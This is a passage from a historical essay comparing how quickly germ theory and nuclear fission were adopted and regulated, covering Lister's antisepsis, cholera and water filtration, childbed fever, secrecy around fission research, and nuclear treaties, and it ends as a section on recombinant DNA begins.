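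Even so, the table contains better evidence for Lister than the before-and-after comparison he published, because it compares patients in the same hospital in the same years. Between 1867 and 1869 he lost one of twelve arm amputees, while the infirmary as a whole lost between a third and three-fifths of its patients. If each of his twelve had faced even odds of dying, the chance of one death or none would have been about 1 in 300. His colleagues may have treated worse injuries, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

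The infirmary's death rate for arm amputations fell slowly, from peaks of up to 37 per cent in the 1870s to about 15 per cent by 1895. Hamilton points out that wages rose and typhus declined over the same period, and better-fed patients may simply have resisted infection better.

### Lawson Tait and the clean-water surgeons

Surgeons tried Lister's method quickly. In 1868 and 1869, thirteen surgeons from the ten major London hospitals reported on it in *The Lancet*. Some were enthusiastic, and others had already given it up as useless.

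Lawson Tait, who worked in Wakefield and later in Birmingham, thought that thorough washing was enough. In 1868 he reported on twelve compound fractures that he had expected to heal cleanly. Only the two he had treated with Lister's acid paste had festered. In 1882 he published the results of a hundred operations to remove diseased ovaries. He had used none of Lister's precautions, and three patients died. He also spent more than two years diluting the acid by stages and found that his patients recovered most easily when he used plain water.

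These results have a plausible explanation. Carbolic acid irritates living tissue, and *Making the medical mask* (Schlich and Strasser, 2022) describes how Lister himself operated in an old frock coat and paid little attention to general cleanliness. Tait opposed germ theory, but his soap and water must have removed many germs.

But his figures had the same faults as Lister's. Removing an ovary is not comparable to amputating a crushed limb, and a skilful surgeon will lose fewer patients whatever he washes with. The experiment with diluted acid was published only as a summary without numbers.

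Some of the opposition was prejudice. Thomas Nunneley of Leeds attacked antisepsis at the British Medical Association's meeting in 1869 and admitted that he had never tried it. But the London surgeon William Savory was right when he complained in 1879 that Lister had still not produced comparative figures. Lister refused to, saying that statistics could prove anything or nothing.

*The Lancet* repeatedly suggested that a teaching hospital set aside one ward for antisepsis and compare it with the others. No hospital seems to have done so. At the death rates Lister claimed, forty amputations with antisepsis and forty without would probably have settled the argument.

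### How surgeons learned the method

Even surgeons who believed Lister found his methods hard to copy. *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* (Worboys 2013) quotes his early instructions for dressing an abscess. The surgeon dissolved carbolic acid in boiled linseed oil, mixed six teaspoonfuls of the solution with powdered chalk to make a putty, and spread it on a sheet of tin about six inches square. One patient needed fresh putty regularly for four months. Lister later added a device that sprayed a mist of acid over the operation, and he kept revising the dressings he used.

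Critics said the many changes proved that the earlier versions had been defective. Worboys agrees with Lister's followers, who called the changes improvements, and he interprets the long articles as an attempt to teach manual skill in writing. He also thinks the critics had very good reasons for their doubts, given what surgeons knew at the time.

Lister's supporters had an explanation for every failure of his antiseptic method. When Nunneley said that surgeons in Leeds had abandoned it, his colleague Pridgin Teale wrote to Lister that they had not, and that any lack of success was probably due to surgeons not following the rules properly. Teale may have been right, but nobody can test a method if its supporters blame every failure on the user.

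Surgeons learned antiseptic methods more by watching than by reading. Lister's students in Glasgow and Edinburgh saw him operate, dressed wounds under his supervision, and took his practices to posts elsewhere. He also operated in front of visiting surgeons at the British Medical Association's 1875 meeting. The first reference book on antiseptic surgery did not appear until 1880. William Watson Cheyne, a former student who had followed Lister to London, published a fuller one in 1882, with drawings of the surgeon's hands at work.

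Surgeons in continental Europe accepted the theory more readily. Doctors in France and Italy had already used carbolic acid on wounds before 1867, and Tröhler adds that German and Swiss surgeons found it easier than the British did to adopt ideas from the laboratory. In the 1880s, surgeons in German-speaking countries used Koch's techniques to trace where bacteria came from. They then tried to keep bacteria out of the wound by sterilizing whatever touched it, a practice they called asepsis. Cleanliness, which Tait had argued for, was central to asepsis.

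The benefit of asepsis was again hard to see. Johannes Mikulicz, a surgeon in Breslau, had a steriliser for dressings and a cooker for instruments, and in 1897 he began covering his mouth and nose with gauze. Yet he wrote that the change from antisepsis to asepsis had apparently not improved his results.

### Ether and visible benefits

Ether anaesthesia met far less resistance. Within four months of Morton's demonstration, surgeons had used it in almost every capital in Europe, and by June 1847 it had reached most regions of the world.

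Gawande gives two main reasons why surgeons adopted ether faster than antisepsis. Pain is immediate and obvious, whereas germs are invisible and an infection shows itself only days later. Ether also made operating easier for the surgeon, while carbolic acid burned his hands. Gawande rejects explanations based on money or strangeness, because both methods promised surgeons more paying patients and both required them to believe something odd. He also rejects technical difficulty, since ether inhalers needed constant adjustment and chloroform, which many surgeons preferred, killed patients if the dose was wrong.

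Two cases can't establish a rule, and other cases fit this one badly. The effect of nitrous oxide on pain was just as visible, yet surgeons ignored it for more than forty years after Humphry Davy suggested using the gas in surgery. British and German surgeons dealt with the same invisible germs and stinging acid but accepted Lister's method at different speeds. Semmelweis's handwashing was much simpler than Lister's dressings but was no better accepted.

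A narrower explanation is that the speed of adoption depends on how many patients a doctor must treat before he can tell whether a method works. One patient is enough to show that ether works. But if a surgeon tried antisepsis in five amputations and matched Lister's death rate, there was a 56 per cent chance that at least one patient would die. About one in twenty surgeons who kept to the old methods would have had five patients in a row survive. Honest surgeons comparing such small numbers of cases were bound to disagree.

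### Hamburg, Altona and cholera

City governments had the same difficulty, because people could not tell which water would have given them cholera. In 1854 Snow found a way to measure the risk by comparing cholera deaths among the customers of two companies that supplied the same streets in south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames within the city, while the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream, away from the sewage. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 houses supplied by Lambeth.

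Most experts at the time did not accept Snow's explanation that contaminated water spread cholera. However, Parliament had already passed a law in 1852 requiring London's water companies to filter household water and stop drawing it from the tidal Thames. Parliament acted because the water was foul, but the same measures were suited to preventing cholera.

Hamburg had no such rule. It pumped unfiltered water from the River Elbe upstream of the city. Altona, the Prussian town next door, took its water from below Hamburg, after the river had received the sewage of nearly 800,000 people, but filtered it through sand. In 1892 cholera killed about 8,600 people in Hamburg and about 300 in Altona, which had roughly a quarter as many inhabitants.

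The boundary between Hamburg's and Altona's water supplies ran along a street. *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, a December 1893 column in *The Hospital*, summarizes an article by the bacteriologist Grace Frankland, which reported that cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg's water while those across the road with Altona's had not one case. When the disease suddenly returned to Altona, investigators traced it to a filter that had frozen and stopped holding back bacteria.

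People on opposite sides of a street breathe the same air, so miasma could not explain the difference. Koch had identified the cholera bacterium about nine years earlier, and the German government sent him to Hamburg during the epidemic. Yet Max von Pettenkofer, Germany's most eminent hygienist, still held that bacteria could not cause an epidemic without the right soil conditions. In October 1892 he drank a culture of the cholera bacterium to prove his point and had only mild diarrhoea.

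Hamburg's leaders had argued for years about the cost of filtration and had begun building a plant shortly before the epidemic. They hurried the work, and filtered water reached the city in May 1893. The city also founded an institute of hygiene, and in 1900 Germany adopted a national epidemics law.

### The dispute over American water

Economists still disagree about how many lives water filtration saved in the United States. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 large cities between 1900 and 1940. Because the cities introduced filtration, chlorination, sewage treatment and milk standards at different times, the economists could estimate the effect of each measure separately. Filtration was associated with an 11 to 12 per cent fall in infant mortality. None of the other measures appeared to contribute to the decline in deaths.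 In their NBER summary, *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, they add that filtration greatly reduced typhoid deaths and cut deaths from diarrhoea and enteritis by 14 per cent.

These effects are small compared with an earlier estimate by David Cutler and Grant Miller, who credited filtration with 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality in 13 cities. Anderson and colleagues found transcription errors in Cutler and Miller's data. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect on infant mortality by two-thirds, and using the Census Bureau's population estimates throughout halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

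In a comment also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accept that there were mistakes and that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought. Their corrected figure for total mortality is still 38 per cent.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the population figures used to calculate death rates, because the census counted people only once every ten years. If a city's population figure jumps in the year its filters open, its calculated death rate falls even if just as many people die. The two sides also disagree about how to treat years when a plant ran for only a few months.

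Filtration clearly prevented typhoid. The 38 per cent figure is less certain because it depends heavily on population data, and Cutler and Miller concede that ideal data are hard to find. But Anderson and colleagues have not shown that clean water mattered little overall, because their data begin in 1900, when the decline in deaths was already well under way. An average can also hide a benefit to some groups. In a related study, chlorination had no observable effect on mortality among white infants but reduced it by 9 per cent among Black infants.

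The American campaign against tuberculosis better shows how the public took up germ theory. In the early 1900s, hundreds of local associations handed out leaflets, states and towns banned spitting in public and shared drinking cups, and people changed their habits. Deaths from tuberculosis fell from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 71 in 1930, but the NBER summary reports that these measures made no meaningful contribution to the fall. State sanatoriums reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4 per cent, and requiring cases to be reported had a modest effect.

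### Childbed fever into the 1930s

In 1871 Florence Nightingale asked whether maternity hospitals should close, since so many of their patients died. The hospitals survived because obstetricians made Lister's antiseptic methods routine in the 1880s. By Loudon's account, deaths in these hospitals fell dramatically within a few years.

Most women gave birth at home, where there was no such improvement. Charles Cullingworth described the problem in an 1897 address to the Obstetrical Society, printed in *The Hospital* as *On the Undiminished Mortality from Puerperal Fever in England and Wales*. Childbed fever had almost disappeared from maternity hospitals, but across the country it was killing more women than when records began in 1847. Some of the rise occurred because officials had begun to question vague death certificates and reclassify some of the deaths. Cullingworth thought the increase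 was real even after allowing for this.

He blamed untrained midwives for much of the disease, especially in Wales and Lancashire, but it was also common in Hampstead and other wealthy parts of London, where good doctors were plentiful. He said many of these doctors poured a few drops of carbolic acid into their washing water and believed they had taken every precaution.

These doctors had difficulty learning from experience. In Merthyr Tydfil, childbed fever killed 4.7 mothers per thousand births, the highest rate in Wales. Someone who attended fifty births a year there would have lost a patient to it about once in four years, and could easily have attributed the death to bad luck. Staff at a large maternity hospital would have seen the pattern within months.

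The Midwives Act of 1902 required midwives in England and Wales to train and register. The Medical Magazine's *Childbed Mortality* (1915) reports that Sir Halliday Croom credited the act with lowering deaths from childbed fever in England to 1.64 per thousand and pointed out that Scotland, which the act did not cover, had seen no such improvement. The comparison is crude, but it is the best evidence here that a rule made a difference. The act did not apply to doctors, and nobody could enforce antiseptic precautions in a private house.

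Officials did not know how common puerperal fever was. In 1906 London recorded 187 deaths from it but only 366 cases, which would mean that about half of those who caught it died. The Hospital's *Puerperal Fever in London in 1906* (1908) concluded that the disease was less deadly than that and that a great many cases went unreported.

In the early 1930s, about four mothers died per thousand births in England and Wales, counting all causes, which was not much below the rate in the 1850s. London's health report for 1949, in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, dates the substantial decline to the introduction of sulphonamides in the mid-1930s. These were the first drugs that worked well against streptococcus, the bacterium that caused most childbed fever. Doctors could give them after an infection had begun, so a mother's life no longer depended entirely on whether her attendants had washed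 properly. In 1949, for the first time, no woman in London died of sepsis following childbirth, though fourteen died of it after abortions.

### The four measures for germ theory

Semmelweis, Snow and Lister each provide a possible starting point, so the table gives the start date for every lag.

| Measure | Start date | Event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, London hospitals | 1867, Lister's first articles | 1868 to 1869, surgeons report trying the method | 1 to 2 |
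| Adoption lag, Hamburg's water | 1854, Snow's comparison | 1893, filters open | 39 |
| First rule | 1847, handwashing in Vienna | 1847, Semmelweis's order to his students | 0 |
| Lasting settlement, English midwifery | 1847, handwashing in Vienna | 1902, the Midwives Act | 55 |
| Professional uptake, surgeons | 1867, Lister's first articles | late 1880s to 1890s, antisepsis becomes routine | 20 to 30 |
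| Professional uptake, maternity hospitals | 1847, handwashing in Vienna | 1880s, antisepsis becomes routine | 33 to 42 |
| Social uptake, United States | 1876, Koch's work on anthrax | early 1900s, campaigns against spitting and shared cups | about 25 to 35 |

The zero for the first rule is accurate, but it makes uptake look faster than it was because the order applied to only one clinic in one hospital. London's surgeons were almost as quick to try Lister's method, but many of them then dropped it. Home births have no row because uptake among the doctors and midwives who attended them was still incomplete when the sulphonamides arrived, 88 years after Semmelweis introduced chlorine handwashing.

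## Nuclear fission, 1938 to the present

Physicists accepted nuclear fission within weeks, because any laboratory with a neutron source could repeat the experiment and see the result the same day. Doctors, by contrast, had argued about germs for half a century, partly because a single case was such weak evidence. The physicists did disagree about whether to share their findings.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium in the sample. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons and a barium nucleus has 56, and no known nuclear reaction had removed more than a few particles. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled to Sweden from the Nazis. Over Christmas she and her nephew, Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They calculated that each split released about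 200 million electron volts of energy, whereas burning a carbon atom releases about four electron volts.

People had talked about atomic energy for decades before fission was discovered. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, and H. G. Wells later put atomic bombs in a novel. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) examines how people reacted in 1939 to the discovery of fission. It was common knowledge that a bomb had become more likely, but few people thought hard about the consequences. Physicists assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

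### Neutrons per fission

A neutron triggers each fission, so a chain reaction continues only if each fission releases, on average, at least one neutron that triggers another. Call that average k. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in all. If k is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. If k is 2, the number doubles at every step. In a bomb, 80 steps take less than a millionth of a second, and by then one fission has become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

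Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms without causing a fission, so a chain reaction requires each fission to release well over one neutron on average. In January 1939 nobody knew how many it released. The average is about 2.5, so two in every five must cause another fission to sustain the reaction.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits easily. One way to sustain a chain reaction is to separate out the uranium-235, which is known as enrichment. The other is to slow the neutrons with a light material called a moderator, since slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor with a moderator can run on natural uranium, and it also turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

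### Szilard's plan and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on it and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British authorities. Szilard didn't succeed, and Wellerstein thinks officials had some reason to treat him as a crank.

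Szilard also suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with trusted laboratories in a few countries. He complained that many people would think action premature until it was too late. Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 45 years later. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened next from the letters and later recollections of those involved.

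Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He warned that chain reactions might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

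Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing separately and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Their groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked this but agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

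On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret.

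Joliot's team refused for several reasons. They thought that nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons, and they needed to publish first to attract money for it. The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support. They also thought that copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. Finally, because of an inaccurate press release, they believed that a team in Washington had already published the same discovery. The Washington team had seen only the neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the mistake, but Joliot cabled on 7 April that he would publish.

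The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it is. With 3.5 neutrons per fission, fewer than three in ten need to cause another fission to sustain the reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments, which began to support research.

Katja Grace wrote a 72-page case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), lists among her conclusions that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That seems too strong, because fission had been discovered in Germany and was already public, and newspapers were discussing atomic bombs. But Weart found that in early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the kind of neutron experiment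 Joliot published. If both had kept quiet, other countries might have started their programmes some months later.

### The American review of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. President Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee after receiving a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein, but the committee did nothing about secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

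Szilard was already trying to keep fission research out of print. He had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on reactor design, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis already in proof. He also proposed paying young physicists extra to compensate for the publications they gave up. When Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, and so would make a good moderator, Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side.

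The earlier finding that carbon absorbed few neutrons was probably the most useful secret. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many. They turned to heavy water, a much rarer moderator, and never obtained enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make the element now called plutonium.

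Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists announcing neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen its connection with fission and had accidentally revealed part of the route to plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors to ask them to voluntarily send him any paper on fission. His committee would either clear it for publication or circulate it only to a limited number of researchers. He told authors he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates.

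Nearly everyone agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. During the war TIME reported that so little open research remained that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, and APS News (2024) describes the editors' letters about releasing them.

According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany down but may not have mattered much, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. It employed perhaps 1,000 people. When the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, he named a very small sum.

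Wellerstein thinks the secrecy campaign mattered more than the famous letter to Roosevelt. He credits the American bomb project to British scientists, who concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and persuaded Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. Breit's review developed into civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. In a discussion of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*), Michael Falcone notes that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one. The system's founders expected most of it to end soon after the war.

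### How Soviet physicists read the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. No American responded in print. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb.

Flerov joined the air force after Germany invaded, but he kept looking for new research on uranium. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that articles on the subject had vanished from foreign journals and concluded that the work had become a military secret. He wrote to scientists and officials, and eventually to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

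Flerov was right, but the Soviet government had better information. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of the historian David Holloway's work (1995) traces Soviet awareness of the American and German programmes to a *New York Times* article of 1940. By October 1941 a spy had sent Moscow the British report showing that a bomb was feasible. Officials did not act on it at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says that Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942 after hearing of German work.

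British censorship also had a gap. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium an explosive chain reaction needs. In a secret memorandum, he and Frisch then used the method to show that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons of ordinary uranium. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton read the published paper and calculated a figure of 10 kilograms.

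### The Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book, treats that fact as the biggest secret of all. The US government published an official history of the project that same month, but the law on what else physicists could say was unclear. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group who sent a publisher a book on nuclear physics in early 1946 and ran into trouble, though they insisted any physicist could have worked out its contents from published sources.

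The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The act also made information about atomic weapons and fissile material secret, as "restricted data", from the moment anyone produced it. This applied even to a bomb design by a physicist who worked at home and had never seen a government document.

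The same summer, the United States proposed international control. Bush had lobbied for it during the war and warned President Truman in September 1945 that a secret arms race "can lead to a very unhappy world." In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect everything else. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange inspection later. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

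A friendlier offer would probably have failed too. Bohr wanted Stalin to be told about the bomb before it was used, as a basis for cooperation. Holloway was sympathetic to this idea when he began his research, but gave it up because he came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans said. He still thinks that telling Stalin might have reduced the later distrust. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments never discussed the substance of the problem. In January 1946, five months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, to spare no expense.

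### Uranium as a chokepoint

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, hoped to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to become Soviet territory, and Groves had arranged the bombing of a German uranium plant.

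At first this worked. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough ore. Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. But uranium had seemed scarce mainly because few people had looked for it, and in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the Soviet atomic project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

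The need for factories to make plutonium and highly enriched uranium was a bigger obstacle. Bush expected the American project to cost $400 million, and it cost $2 billion. Soviet engineers had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Spies had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but they still had to make the plutonium. They had planned to have bombs in 1947 but did not test one until 29 August 1949.

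Since then, control of nuclear weapons has depended on the plants that make fissile material as well as on uranium ore. An enrichment plant or plutonium reactor is expensive and hard to hide, and for decades few states could build one. Inspectors can measure how much material enters and leaves it.

### Treaties and inspection

The Soviet Union did not announce its first nuclear test. Truman revealed it three weeks later, after American instruments had picked up traces of the explosion. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, notes that the detection system was ready barely in time, and that without it the test might have stayed secret. Such a system allowed a government to check on some of what a rival was doing without entering the country.

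Governments banned some nuclear activities long before others, partly because some were easier to detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from small earthquakes. To verify a ban on underground tests, the United States had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

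Peaceful nuclear power needed a different kind of checking because the same reactors and fuel plants can serve a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian uses and inspects facilities to make sure nobody diverts material from them. At first its inspectors could go only where governments had agreed to let them in.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, required much more inspection. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons if they joined, but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors could still miss a weapons programme. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran one in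 secret, and the agency uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Safety rules inside the United States took longer still. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and critics said it could not do both properly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing in January 1975.

### Nine nuclear states

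In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. In 2026 there are nine: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

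The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The gap between Kennedy's figure and the real one overstates the success, because he was describing a possibility that worried him. Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and bombs were expensive. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. But inspection gave a state that did not want a bomb some assurance that its neighbours were not building one, which neither the expense of bombs nor American pressure could have provided.

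Limiting the number of nuclear states did not prevent dangerous accidents in those that had the weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain under American depth charges reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is said to have talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

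In each of these cases, a switch or a person prevented a disaster. One could conclude that the safeguards worked, or that they were inadequate, because a safe system should not depend on one switch or one officer's judgement.

Luck may have played a small or a large part in the absence of nuclear war. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent every year since then, the chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years would have been 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 10 per cent. The absence of war therefore makes an annual risk of 3 per cent unlikely, but it is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent.

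### Arms limits after New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. New START, the last treaty in that series, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and expired on 5 February 2026. It had already lost much of its value because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

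Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a while. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China.

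Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing risks, but no negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, points out that the three countries said the same about nuclear war in 2022, with a stronger commitment to disarmament, and that they have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without concrete results.

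The number of nuclear weapons was already rising before the treaty ended. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, called this the first increase since the end of the Cold War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but the states without nuclear weapons accepted it partly in exchange for a promise of disarmament talks.

### The four measures for fission

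The table counts from January 1939, when Hahn and Strassmann published their results.

| Measure | Event | Years after January 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, United States | December 1942, first reactor; July 1945, first bomb test | 4; 6.5 |
| Adoption lag, Soviet Union | August 1949, first bomb test | 10.5 |
| First rule | June 1940, Breit's review of papers | 1.5 |
| Lasting settlement, US secrecy law | August 1946, the Atomic Energy Act | 7.5 |
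| Lasting settlement, spread of weapons | March 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 |
| Lasting settlement, US reactor safety | January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 36 |
| Professional uptake, fission physicists | 1940 to 1943, from voluntary review to military secrecy | 1 to 4 |
| Social uptake, knowledge of the bomb | August 1945, Hiroshima | 6.5 |
| Social uptake, electricity | 1954 to 1957, first power stations supply public grids | 15 to 18 |

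Szilard's agreement of spring 1939 does not count as a first rule, because Joliot refused to join and it collapsed within weeks. The table also omits the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits of 1972 to 2026, because they were a series of temporary agreements with different terms and some gaps between them.

The secrecy law came much sooner than the other two settlements and was the easiest to make. Congress could pass it alone, and the government already owned the laboratories and employed most of the people whose knowledge was worth keeping secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required rival governments to agree and other countries to admit inspectors. Five states had tested a nuclear bomb by the time it came into force.

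## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to the present

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, and apparently every laboratory agreed. Szilard's plan to keep fission research quiet had collapsed in 1939 because one laboratory refused to join.

### Cutting and joining DNA

DNA is a double chain of four chemical units, or bases: A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G. Bacteria produce restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, cuts at GAATTC, a six-base sequence that would occur by chance about once in every 4,096 (4⁶) bases. It cuts the two strands at slightly different points, which leaves a short single-stranded tail, AATT, on each piece.

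Any two of these tails can pair, even if one piece of DNA came from a frog and the other from a bacterium. A biologist mixes the pieces, lets the tails pair up, and adds a second enzyme to seal the joints. Usually one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. Once inside a bacterium, the enlarged ring is copied along with the foreign gene every time the cell divides. A bacterium that divides every half-hour has about a billion descendants after fifteen hours.

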